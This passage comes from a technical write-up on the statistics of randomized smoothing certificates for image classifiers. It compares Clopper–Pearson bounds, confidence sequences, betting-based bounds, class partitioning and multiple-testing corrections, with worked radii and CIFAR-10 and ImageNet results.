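Each check on its own gives a false bound in less than 0.1% of runs, as Clopper–Pearson guarantees, but the three checks together give one in 0.173% of runs. The certifier stops when the count is high and keeps sampling otherwise, so its final count no longer follows a binomial distribution.

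If the checks never stop, the bound is certain to fail eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the count keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln t) standard deviations above its expected value, where t is the number of votes so far. This level grows without limit, so it eventually passes the 3.09 standard deviations that α = 0.001 allows, but only at around 10^51 votes. Chance crossings happen much earlier, and a certifier is more likely to meet a moderate excess like the one in the table.

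Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in the neighbouring field of statistical model checking, which uses simulations to estimate the probability that a system reaches a given state. Many published methods simulate until the interval is narrow enough and use the full failure probability at every check. Their correctness proofs assume that the error rate at the moment of stopping equals the error rate at a fixed sample size, which is not true in general. The mistake can be hard to notice in practice. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where implementations based on it reliably fail. Clopper–Pearson is less conservative, and they cite a 2010 analysis by J. Frey showing that stopping at a preset interval width makes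 it invalid for some parameters.

If the certifier stops early only to abstain, it can keep the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at n = 100,000 with the full α. Abstaining never produces a false certificate, so these early checks can only lower the failure rate. Early checks cause a problem only when they can issue a certificate.

### What a confidence sequence guarantees

A confidence sequence gives a lower bound L_t after every vote t, such that

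P(L_t ≤ p for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

for every true probability p. A fixed-n bound promises this only for a single t chosen in advance, so a different 0.1% of runs can fail at each t. In a confidence sequence, all the failures at all times have to fit into the same 0.1% of runs.

Early stopping is safe exactly when this condition holds. If all the bounds hold, so does the one at which the certifier stops, whatever the reason for stopping. Conversely, if some bound were too high in more than a fraction α of runs, a certifier that happened to stop at the first such bound would fail too often.

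Because all the lower bounds hold simultaneously, the certifier can always report the highest one so far. Voráček's algorithms do this, so later votes never lower the reported bound. They also compute an upper bound on p, which the certifier uses to decide when to give up on a radius. As in CERTIFY, the votes must be separate from the preliminary ones used to pick the class.

### Checking only when the sample has doubled

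The first construction computes the Clopper–Pearson bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and gives each check its own share of α. At t = 2^k the share is

α_k = α/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to

α · [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = α.

By the union bound, the chance that any of these infinitely many checks gives too high a bound is at most α. Between checks the certifier keeps the highest bound so far, which remains valid. (Voráček's pseudocode shifts the shares by one place so that it can also check after the first vote, which makes little difference later on. His theorem uses the randomized version of Clopper–Pearson, but the ordinary version is valid too.)

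The smaller share lowers the bound, but only slightly, because α enters through its logarithm:

ln(1/α_k) = ln(1/α) + ln(k(k + 1)).

With k = log₂ t, the second term is about 2 ln(log₂ t), which is the source of the log log t in the theory of confidence sequences. At t = 65,536, k is 16 and this term adds 5.6 to the 6.9 from α = 0.001.

Checking after every vote with shares α/(t(t + 1)) would also be valid, but the added term would be about 2 ln t, or 23 at t = 100,000. The shares can't shrink much more slowly, because even shares proportional to 1/t have an infinite sum. Waiting for the sample to double avoids this large term and loses little, because the last check always includes at least half of the votes so far. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can have a smaller order of width.

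The shares have to match the spacing of the checks. Kueffner and colleagues show that halving the share at every check is a bad choice if the checks are evenly spaced, because the interval's width never shrinks to zero. For example, if the certifier checks every 100 votes and halves the share each time, the lower bound stays below 2^(−1/100), or 0.9931, no matter how many votes are drawn, even if they all agree.

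In his experiments, Voráček checked each time the sample grew by 10% instead of each time it doubled, and gave the kth check a share of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). These shares also add up to α. The bound stays nearly up to date, but by the time there are 100,000 votes, α has to cover about 120 checks instead of 16.

### Betting against every candidate

The second construction allows a check after every vote without dividing α. It adapts the betting game for soft scores to hard votes. The gambler again starts with one unit of money against each candidate probability p, but now bets on whether the next vote will go to the class. A winning bet that it will pays 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet that it won't pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake.

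The gambler divides all the money between the two outcomes, staking a share q on a vote for the class and 1 − q on a vote against it. If p is the true probability, the expected factor by which the money changes is

p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

The game is therefore fair at the true p for any q. At other values of p, a gambler with a good estimate of the true probability makes money.

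To make the money grow as fast as possible, q should be the true probability, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. The gambler doesn't know that probability and has to estimate it from earlier votes. The plain vote fraction would be ruinous. After a first vote for the class it equals 1, so the gambler would stake everything on the next vote going the same way and lose it all at the first dissent. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate avoids this by adding half a vote to each side:

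q = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1),

where H is the number of votes for the class among the first t.

If every vote goes to the class, the gambler testing p = 1/2 bets 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8 of the current money on the class in the first four votes, and the rest against it. Winning bets pay double, so a starting sum of 1 becomes 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.375 after those votes. The total passes 1/α = 1,000 at the thirteenth vote, and the certifier then excludes p = 1/2. The doubling construction needs 16 unanimous votes to exclude 1/2, and Clopper–Pearson with n fixed in advance needs 10.

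#### Why the bound is valid

The certifier drops a candidate value of p as soon as the gambler's money reaches 1/α. The procedure fails only if it ever drops the true p. The probability of this is at most α by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to the whole game.

Suppose p is the true probability and the gambler stops on reaching 1/α or after N votes, whichever comes first. Stopping early doesn't change the expected money in a fair game, so the gambler still ends with 1 unit on average. By Markov's inequality, the final amount is at least 1/α with probability at most α. Since the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the final amount is that large exactly when the money reached 1/α within the first N votes. This holds for every N, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

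According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The inequality is somewhat loose because the gambler's money jumps at each vote and can overshoot 1/α, but the effect is usually small.

#### Why the surviving candidates form an interval

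The certifier can't run a separate game for each of infinitely many candidates. Fortunately, the gambler's stakes depend only on the votes, not on p, so one set of stakes serves for all of them. Let Q be the product of the shares that the gambler staked on the outcomes that actually occurred. After t votes, the logarithm of the money in the game against p is

ln W(p) = ln Q − H·ln p − (t − H)·ln(1 − p).

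Both −ln p and −ln(1 − p) are convex in p, meaning that their graphs curve upwards. Their weighted sum is convex too, with its lowest point at the vote fraction H/t. A convex function lies below a given level on a single interval, so the candidates whose games are still below 1/α have no gaps between them. The certifier finds the two ends of this interval by repeatedly halving a search range. This doesn't work for every betting bound, because the surviving candidates can have gaps between them if the stakes depend on the candidate.

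For a preset radius, the calculation is even simpler. The money depends only on the number of votes for the class, not their order, so the certifier can work out in advance how many votes it needs at each t. Voráček shows that a table of these thresholds for up to N votes takes at most 2N short steps to compute. During certification, the program only has to look up a threshold.

#### What the estimate costs

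A gambler who knew the final vote fraction H/t in advance and bet according to it every time would end with wealth exp(t·KL(H/t ‖ p)), where KL is the relative entropy from the Chernoff bound. The Krichevsky–Trofimov gambler ends with less wealth by a factor of about √(πt/2), or √(πt) if the votes are unanimous. The betting bound is therefore the Chernoff bound with ln(1/α) replaced by ln(1/α) + ½·ln(πt/2). At 100,000 votes the added term is 6.0, or 6.3 if the votes are unanimous.

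### The two running cases

For 100,000 unanimous votes, Q is about 1/√(100,000π), or 1/560, and the betting bound is

(0.001/560)^(1/100,000) = 0.999868.

The doubling construction made its last check at 65,536 votes with a share of α/272, so its bound is

(0.001/272)^(1/65,536) = 0.999809.

The table also gives the bounds for the second running case, assuming that the 1,000 dissenting votes arrive evenly.

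| Bound | All votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for per 100,000 | 99,000 votes agree | Dissenting votes allowed for per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, n fixed in advance | 0.999931 | 6.9 | 0.98899 | 1,101 |
| Betting | 0.999868 | 13.2 | 0.98832 | 1,168 |
| Union bound, check at every 10% growth | 0.999839 | 16.1 | 0.98828 | 1,172 |
| Union bound, check at every doubling | 0.999809 | 19.1 | 0.98815 | 1,185 |

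Most of the loss in the doubling construction comes from dividing α. With the full α, the bound from the check at 65,536 votes would have allowed for 10.5 dissenting votes per 100,000 instead of 19.1. The bound is most outdated just before the next check, at 131,072 votes.

Matching the Clopper–Pearson bound requires many more votes. With unanimous votes, the betting bound reaches 0.999931 after about 196,500 votes, and the doubling construction reaches it at its check after 262,144. When 1% of the votes dissent, the betting bound needs about 277,000 votes to reach 0.98899.

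The union bound gives narrower intervals than betting in very long runs. Voráček proves that its width is of order √((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t), the best possible, while the width of the betting interval is of order √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t). These formulas omit constant factors, which matter more at realistic sample sizes than the difference between ln t and ln ln t. For unanimous votes, the doubling construction gives the higher bound just after its check at 65,536 votes, but betting overtakes it by about 68,300. The doubling construction stays ahead permanently only after about 10^20 votes. Even with checks each time the sample grows by 10%, the union bound needs several hundred million votes before it is always ahead.

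### Tests against a four-stage method

Horváth and colleagues had already devised a way to stop early when the radius r is fixed beforehand. Certifying r requires p_A to be at least Φ(r/σ), so the question is whether p_A lies above or below a known threshold. After picking the class as usual, their method works in stages:

1. Draw 100 fresh votes and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α/4. If it reaches the threshold, certify.
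2. Compute an upper bound on p_A from the same votes. If it is below the threshold, abstain.
3. If neither bound settles the question, repeat both steps with 1,000 fresh votes, then 10,000, then 120,000. If the last stage does not certify, abstain.

The union bound over four stages keeps the total failure probability at most α. The upper bound has a separate error rate, β, because a mistake there can lose a certificate but can't create a false one. The last stage uses 120,000 votes to make up for its smaller share of α, so that if all the votes agree, the lower bound is the same as for 100,000 unanimous votes at the full α.

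Horváth and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, using a network trained with Gaussian noise. For a radius of 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of the inputs, and the method used 20 times fewer samples than a fixed n of 100,000. For a radius of 0.75, it used only 5.9 times fewer. A larger radius requires a p_A closer to 1, and a small number of votes can't establish that, even if they all agree. At α/4, for example, 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.920.

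Voráček compared his two constructions with this method on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-40-2 network with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. He measured the average number of votes needed to decide each radius, then repeated the experiment with a retrained network.

| Network | Radius | Betting | Union bound | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| First | 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
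| First | 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 2,206 | 2,665 | 4,150 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 1,665 | 1,674 | 2,266 |
| Retrained | 2 | 3,932 | 3,717 | 4,760 |

Both constructions needed fewer votes than the four-stage method in every row, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. On the first network at radius 0.5, betting also cut the time per image from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. Betting needed fewer votes than the union bound in five of the six rows, but several of these differences are small compared with the reported variation. Voráček also tested uniform noise, which certifies a radius in the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With this noise, betting needed 138 votes at radius 0.5, compared with 423 for the four-stage method, but the savings were smaller at larger radii.

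Much of the difference comes from the stages. At radius 0.5 the threshold is 0.691, and betting can certify after 25 unanimous votes, while the four-stage method always draws at least 100. At radius 2 the threshold is 0.977, and betting needs 459 unanimous votes. The four-stage method can't certify with its first 100, so it draws another 1,000. It also discards the first 100, although it could count them again because the union bound doesn't require the checks to be independent.

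The four-stage method's guarantee on false certificates is as rigorous as that of Voráček's own method, so his label "heuristic" is fair only for the choice of stages. However, the four-stage method always abstains on inputs that need more votes than its last stage provides. A confidence sequence can continue sampling, though a hard input may take a very long time.

The averages depend heavily on inputs whose p_A is close to the threshold. For the threshold of 0.691, betting typically needs about 340 votes for an input with p_A = 0.8, but about 74,000 for one with p_A = 0.70. In a test set of 500 images, a single image with p_A = 0.70 adds about 150 votes to the average. This may be why retraining the network quadrupled the average for betting at radius 0.5, from 531 to 2,206. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact savings.

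In another experiment, Voráček sampled until the two-sided interval was narrower than a preset width. This table gives the average number of votes over 500 images.

| Width | Betting | Union bound | Four-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20,918 | 21,513 | 81,080 |
| 0.02 | 47,215 | 49,198 | 94,900 |
| 0.01 | 199,771 | 197,628 | 768,560 |

Betting does slightly better at the two larger widths, and the union bound does slightly better at the smallest, which requires the longest runs. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference is only about 1%. The method with fixed stages does much worse because it can stop only at the end of a stage, and each stage is about ten times as large as the one before.

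### When a sequence is worth its lower bound

A confidence sequence is worth using when sampling may be able to stop early. The clearest case is deciding whether an input can be certified at a preset radius, which Voráček calls by far the most common task in the robustness literature. Another is sampling until the confidence interval reaches a preset width. A confidence sequence is also useful when sampling may need to continue past 100,000 votes because the result is close.

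Checking the counts during sampling is the wrong method for reporting the largest radius that a fixed number of votes can support. Each extra vote can raise the bound, so the certifier has no reason to stop early, and Clopper–Pearson gives a higher bound from the same n votes. Voráček notes that curves of certified accuracy are also uninformative for an adaptive method, because it stops as soon as it reaches the preset radius and doesn't keep sampling to show that the input is robust at a larger one.

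Some certifiers need only one early check, which loosens the bound much less than a full sequence does. If the certifier assigns a tenth of α to a check after 1,000 votes and the rest to the final count at 100,000, it has to allow for 7.0 dissenting votes after a unanimous final count, instead of 6.9. Dividing α evenly among four checks, the last at 100,000 votes, would raise this to 8.3. The certifier can also use the preliminary votes to choose n for each input. If it fixes n before drawing the votes for the certificate, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound remains valid with the full α.

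Recent work supports betting when the certifier needs a full sequence. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on model-checking problems, scoring each by how many times more samples it needed than the best method on each problem. A betting method for single probabilities scored 1.5. Clopper–Pearson scored 1.6 with checks at roughly doubling intervals and 2.1 with a check after every sample. Their baseline, an earlier method based on Hoeffding's inequality, scored 50. These problems involve many unknown probabilities at once, so the scores may not carry over to smoothing.

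They also suggest that prior knowledge, which a preliminary sample could supply, could improve the bets. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) explains the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy as an average over gamblers who each stake a constant share, and the weights in that average can be changed. A certifier that expects p_A to be close to 1 could stake (H + 1)/(t + 1.1) on the class instead. After 100,000 unanimous votes, this bound allows for 8.1 dissenting votes instead of 13.2, close to Clopper–Pearson's 6.9. In the second running case, it allows for about 1,164 instead of 1,168. The guarantee is unchanged because the game is fair for any stakes chosen before the vote. The drawback is a slightly lower bound when p_A is far from 1, for instance around 0.7.

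A random draw can also raise the final bound. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) strengthens Ville's inequality in this way. The certifier keeps the limit of 1/α while it samples. When it stops, it draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and also drops every candidate whose game has reached U/α. For a unanimous count, this lowers the allowance by one dissenting vote on average, the same gain as randomizing Clopper–Pearson gives. It can also be abused in the same way, by redrawing U. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (2026) treats this randomized final check as part of the current theory of sequential testing.

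Related fields have begun to use these methods for certification. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), for example, uses the same kind of evidence to certify control systems. In smoothing, a fixed n remains common. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies the perceptual hashes used to recognize altered copies of images, draws a fixed number of votes and computes one Clopper–Pearson bound. Park and colleagues list Voráček's early stopping among the ways to reduce the computation needed for certification, but point out that such methods still run the network on noisy copies of every new input.

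## What does the failure probability cover when there are several classes or many inputs?

In CERTIFY, α limits the chance that the lower bound on the top class's probability exceeds the true value for a single input. A certificate that also uses the runner-up's probability depends on two bounds, so the certifier has to divide α between them. Certifying a test set of 10,000 images requires at least 10,000 bounds, and at α = 0.001 each, a handful of them may be wrong.

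### The runner-up class

The two-class radius formula, which LVM-RS also uses, comes from the full theorem of Cohen and colleagues. An attacker who shifts the input by δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and can raise Φ⁻¹(p_B), for the most likely other class B, by at most the same amount. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

CERTIFY replaces p_B with its upper limit, 1 − p_A, so it does not need to estimate p_B. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), this gives the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

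This shortcut treats all the other classes as a single class. If p_A is below 1/2, that combined class has more than half of the probability, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is negative, and the shortcut certifies nothing, even though A may be well ahead of each individual class. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, for example, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ.

Cohen and colleagues chose the shortcut because, in their experiments, most of the noisy copies that missed the top class went to a single runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A close to p_B. In the second running case, the top class gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes. If the other 1,000 votes all go to one class, both formulas give a radius of about 2.29σ. If they are split evenly among ten classes, the shortcut still gives 2.29σ, but the full formula gives 2.64σ.

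On CIFAR-10 with strong noise (σ = 1) and α = 0.001, Voráček measured an average certified radius of 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.61 with bounds on both classes, an increase of 22%. Changing only the bound on p_A could not produce this gain on inputs where p_A is below 1/2.

### Dividing α between two bounds

The full formula needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B that both hold with probability at least 1 − α. By the union bound, a failure probability of α/2 for each is enough. Other ways of splitting α also work, and Voráček found that the choice made no significant difference. For hard votes, both bounds can be Clopper–Pearson. The upper bound on a class's probability is 1 minus the lower bound computed from the votes for all other classes.

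The true runner-up B, the most likely class other than A, is unknown, but the certifier can safely bound the class with the most votes after A instead. B is fixed, so its count is binomial, and an upper bound computed from that count would fall below B's true probability with probability at most α/2. The class the certifier bounds has at least as many votes as B, and more votes give a higher upper bound, so the certifier's bound is at least as high as B's would have been. It can be too low only when B's is too low.

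*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* disputes this division, arguing that α/2 violates the union bound and that, with c classes, each interval needs α/c. Its appendix describes a counterexample only in general terms and leaves the calculation to linked code. The objection would be correct if the intervals for all c classes had to hold at once, but the certificate relies on only two statements, one about A and one about B. The union bound applies to these two however strongly they depend on each other, provided that A is picked using separate votes, as in CERTIFY.

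Dividing α by the number of classes is expensive on ImageNet, which has 1,000 of them. The paper therefore proposes a class-partitioning method:

1. From n₀ preliminary votes, pick the top class and the runner-up, and merge all other classes into one group.
2. While the group has more votes than the runner-up, take out its largest class and treat that class separately.
3. Draw n fresh votes. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other class or group, each at α/c*, where c* is the number of classes and groups, including the top class.
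4. Use the highest of the upper bounds as the bound on p_B.

With n₀ = 100, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, c* was typically between 3 and 5. The paper tested the method on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and reports certified accuracies as curves. With weak noise, the one-bound shortcut did better than dividing α among all classes, and class partitioning nearly matched it. With strong noise, dividing α did better, and class partitioning was comparable to it. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

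The table compares the options for 1,000 classes, 10,000 votes and α = 0.001. In the last column, the top class has 4,500 votes, the runner-up has 2,000, and three other classes have 1,500, 1,000 and 1,000. The preliminary votes are assumed to split in the same proportions.

| Method | Failure probability per bound | Radius, all votes agree | Radius, 4,500 votes against 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, one bound | α | 3.20σ | none |
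| Bounds on the top two classes | α/2 | 3.17σ | 0.31σ |
| Class partitioning | α/3 and α/4 | 3.16σ | 0.31σ |
| Bounds on all 1,000 classes | α/1,000 | 2.99σ | 0.29σ |

Class partitioning is valid, but it can never give a larger radius than two bounds at α/2, because each of its bounds has a smaller failure probability and merging classes into a group can only raise the upper bound. It recovers most of the radius lost by dividing α by 1,000, but that division was unnecessary.

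The shortcut is still slightly better when nearly all the votes agree, because it keeps the full α for one bound. A certifier can use the preliminary votes to choose between the two formulas for each input without affecting the guarantee. If it instead computes both radii from the final votes and reports the larger, the failure probability can be as high as 1.5α.

### Bounding the margin directly

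Two separate bounds guard against the worst cases for A and B at the same time. The certificate depends only on the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so a single bound on the margin could be tighter. For the split of 4,500 against 2,000 votes, a normal approximation suggests such a bound would raise the radius from 0.31σ to about 0.32σ. The gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

For a unanimous count, the most that can be gained is the margin lost by dividing α. With only two classes, the margin is 2·Φ⁻¹(p_A), and no valid deterministic rule can put p_A above the Clopper–Pearson bound, so none can give a larger margin than the shortcut. In the first running case, this limits the radius to 3.81σ, compared with 3.79σ from two bounds at α/2.

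One such method, proposed by Liang, merges all classes except the top two into a third class, then searches over the three probabilities for the smallest margin that the observed counts don't rule out. The search is a difficult optimization problem, and the method also replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial approximation when it uses the margin from the radius formula.

On CIFAR-10, Liang reports higher certified accuracy than with separate Clopper–Pearson bounds. The reported gains are small at first, from 77.4% to 78.0% at radius 0.5 and from 58.2% to 61.4% at radius 2.5. From radius 3 onwards, the separate bounds certify nothing, while Liang's method reportedly certifies 53.8% of the images at every listed radius up to 4.5. The largest radius that any count can support depends on n and α, so the figures from radius 3 onwards can't be judged without both settings and are only claims here.

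### Predictions have their own failure probability

A certificate is a claim that the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius. But a deployed system can't compute g exactly at any input, including an attacked one. It estimates g's answer from noisy copies of the input, and that estimate can be wrong even if the certificate is right.

Cohen and colleagues handle this with a second algorithm, PREDICT. It counts the votes on n noisy copies of the input, then uses only the votes for the top two classes to test whether those classes could be equally likely. If the test's p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. For an input certified at α and attacked within its radius, PREDICT returns a class other than the certified one with probability at most 2α, because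 the certificate and the prediction can each be wrong with probability at most α.

PREDICT needs far fewer votes than certification does. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Those were ordinary images. An attacker who moves an input almost to the edge of its certified radius may bring the top two classes close to a tie, and PREDICT will then abstain most of the time. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because it covers only g's answer, not the number of votes needed to find it.

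### Certified accuracy over a test set

At α = 0.001 per image, a test set of 10,000 images may produce up to 10 false bounds on average. This limit holds even if every image uses the same noise. The actual number is usually lower, because Clopper–Pearson is conservative. If every bound failed independently at the full rate, the chance of at least one false bound would be 99.995%.

How much ten false certificates matter depends on how many images are certified. If 6,000 of the 10,000 images are certified, ten false certificates would be less than 0.2% of the total. If only 100 are certified, ten would be 10%, even though the failure probability for each image is still at most α.

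The certified accuracy that papers report at radius r is the share of images that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues call this figure approximate because CERTIFY occasionally overstates a radius, so the true share of images on which g is both correct and robust at r may be lower. In Appendix D, they show how to convert the approximate figure into a high-probability lower bound on the true certified accuracy. They left this step out of their experiments because the difference is negligible when α is small.

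The binomial distribution gives the size of such a correction. An image is wrongly counted at radius r only if its certificate is false, which has probability at most α. If the noise is independent between images, the number of mistakes among m images is no larger, in distribution, than a binomial count with m trials and probability α. For m = 10,000 and α = 0.001, that count exceeds 21 with probability below 0.001. Subtracting 21 images, or 0.21 percentage points, from the approximate certified accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on the true certified accuracy with 99.9% confidence. For example, 60% would become 59.79%.

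The same correction covers the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius. If the lower bound on p_A holds for an image, its certificate is valid at every radius up to the reported one, so each image contributes at most one mistake however many radii the curve shows. But running CERTIFY at three noise levels and reporting the best result at each radius gives each image three chances of a mistake.

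The correction is larger in percentage points for small test sets. For the 500 ImageNet images that many papers use, the allowance is 4 images, or 0.8 percentage points, which is not quite negligible when two methods differ by only one or two points. The choice of images adds a larger uncertainty. If the certified accuracy is about 50%, a random sample of 500 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and neither α nor the correction accounts for this. Comparing two methods on the same images removes only part of this variation.

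### Making every certificate hold at once

Some users need every certificate in a batch to be right. An engineer might rely only on the inputs with the largest certified radii, for instance. A per-input guarantee doesn't cover a selection made after seeing the results, since false certificates may be more common among the selected inputs. Dividing the total failure probability α equally among the inputs solves this, by the union bound. For 10,000 inputs and α = 0.001, each certificate is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷.

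This is cheaper than it sounds, because ln(1/α) rises only from 6.9 to 16.1.

| Running case, n = 100,000 | Bound at α = 0.001 | Radius | Bound at α = 10⁻⁷ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes agree | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.999839 | 3.60σ |
| 99,000 votes agree | 0.98899 | 2.29σ | 0.98827 | 2.27σ |

The stricter guarantee reduces the largest radius by about 6% and the radius in the second case by about 1%. Keeping the original bounds would take 2.3 times as many votes in the first case and 2.8 times as many in the second.

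A system that answers queries indefinitely has no fixed number of inputs to divide α by. It could give each successive input a smaller share of α, as a confidence sequence does with successive checks, but the certificates would become smaller over time. It could instead limit only the average error rate. A per-input guarantee already does this, because if each input's failure probability is at most α, the average is too.

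### Certificates that hold only on average

If only the average matters, a certifier can save a great deal of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full certificate with a proxy that is faster to compute, such as a rule that approves an input when the model's highest score exceeds a threshold λ. They set λ using a technique called conformal risk control, which provides the average guarantee, although approval alone proves nothing about an individual input.

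They first collect a calibration set of m unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future ones. In the simplest version, they add noise to each input and count how many the proxy would wrongly approve at a given λ. They then choose the smallest λ for which

(1 + number of wrong approvals)/(m + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Adding 1 on the left counts the next, unseen input as a wrong approval. The limit on the right is stricter than α because an attacker may move that input by up to r, which can raise the error rate by an amount that smoothing restricts. With α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate of wrong approvals on the calibration set must stay below 2.7%.

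Zargarbashi and colleagues tested their approach on ImageNet at these values of α, r and σ. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images with 1,950 runs of the network per certificate, and the proxy certified 56.1% with a single run. Both run counts exclude the 50 runs that pick the class. A combined version, which used ordinary smoothing only for the inputs that the proxy rejected, certified 72.4% with an average of 779 runs.

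These percentages describe different guarantees. The proxy's 5% is an average over future inputs, the noise and the choice of calibration set, so the rate may be higher for a particular calibration set. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong.

The average failure rate can also be low even if the proxy always fails on one group of inputs. Suppose one class makes up 5% of the inputs and the proxy wrongly approves every attacked image of that class. The overall rate is still 5%, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee covers an attacker who perturbs inputs from the usual source, but not one who can also choose which inputs to submit. It is therefore reasonable for a high-volume service that can tolerate some errors, but it can't replace a per-input certificate when one wrong approval would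 be serious.

### Floating-point error

All these guarantees assume that the noise added to the input is exactly Gaussian, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results. Voráček and Hein showed in 2023 that floating-point error can make the certificate wrong even if the bound on p_A is correct.

The radius formula assumes that moving the input only shifts the distribution of the noisy copies. Rounding breaks this assumption because the spacing between representable numbers depends on their size. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, if a pixel value is 1 and the noise brings it down to nearly 0, the result is a multiple of about 0.00000006, because the computer stores noise values close to −1 no more finely than that. If the pixel value is 0, adding noise can produce results near 0 that are much more finely spaced. The last digits of a noisy copy can therefore reveal where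 the original input was.

A base classifier that responds to those digits could return class A on almost every noisy copy of x and class B on almost every noisy copy of a nearby input. CERTIFY would then find a p_A close to 1 at x and wrongly certify a radius large enough to include the nearby input. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem's guarantee is supposed to hold for every base classifier. A smaller α or a larger n wouldn't fix the error, because both affect only the estimate of p_A.

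## How much certified radius does each bound give at the same failure probability?

The choice of bound matters most when every vote is for the same class. At α = 0.001, 100,000 unanimous votes give a certified radius of 3.81σ with Clopper–Pearson and 2.52σ with Hoeffding's bound. When 1,000 of the votes go to other classes, the radii are 2.29σ and 2.15σ. When 40,000 do, they are 0.241σ and 0.238σ.

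### From a bound to a radius

A small change in the lower bound L changes the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(L) by

σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(L))

per unit of probability. Here φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. Far from the mean the curve is almost flat against zero, so the radius becomes ever more sensitive to L as L approaches 1.

| L | Radius | Change in radius per unit of probability | Change from one vote in 100,000 |
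|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ | 0.00003σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 0.00006σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ | 0.0004σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ | 0.003σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 2,526σ | 0.025σ |

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, draw attention to this steepness. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds slightly more radius than raising it from 0 to 0.76. (They also describe the sensitivity as close to 0 near p_A = 1/2, but it is 2.5σ there, its lowest value.)

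When the lower bounds on the top-class probability are close to 1, they are easier to compare by the ratio of dissenting votes they allow for than by their difference. If one bound allows for c times as many dissenting votes as another, its radius is smaller by roughly σ·ln(c)/4 for radii between about 3.5σ and 4σ. Doubling the allowance therefore reduces the radius by a little less than 0.2σ. After a unanimous count, empirical Bernstein allows for 17.7 dissenting votes and Clopper–Pearson for 6.9. The ratio is 2.6, so the rule gives a loss of 0.24σ, which matches the exact figure.

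When the votes are unanimous, more samples reduce this loss only slowly, because the ratio stays at about 2.6 for every large n. The gap between the two radii is 0.36σ at 1,000 votes, 0.24σ at 100,000 and still 0.21σ at a million. If a fixed share of the votes dissent, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Voráček shows that the interval's width shrinks like 1/√n when the sample contains many dissenting votes and like 1/n when it contains almost none. With many dissenting votes, the margin becomes small compared with the observed dissent, but with almost none, it makes up nearly all the dissent that the bound allows for, however large n is.

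### The radii side by side

The table gives the radius in units of σ at α = 0.001, computed with CERTIFY's formula and hard votes. For the two confidence sequences, dissenting votes are assumed to arrive evenly. The union-bound sequence is the one that checks at every doubling.

| Bound | 100,000 of 100,000 | 99,000 of 100,000 | 60,000 of 100,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Clopper–Pearson, median draw | 3.84 | 2.29 | 0.241 | 2.50 |
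| Clopper–Pearson | 3.81 | 2.29 | 0.241 | 2.46 |
| Chernoff | 3.81 | 2.28 | 0.238 | 2.46 |
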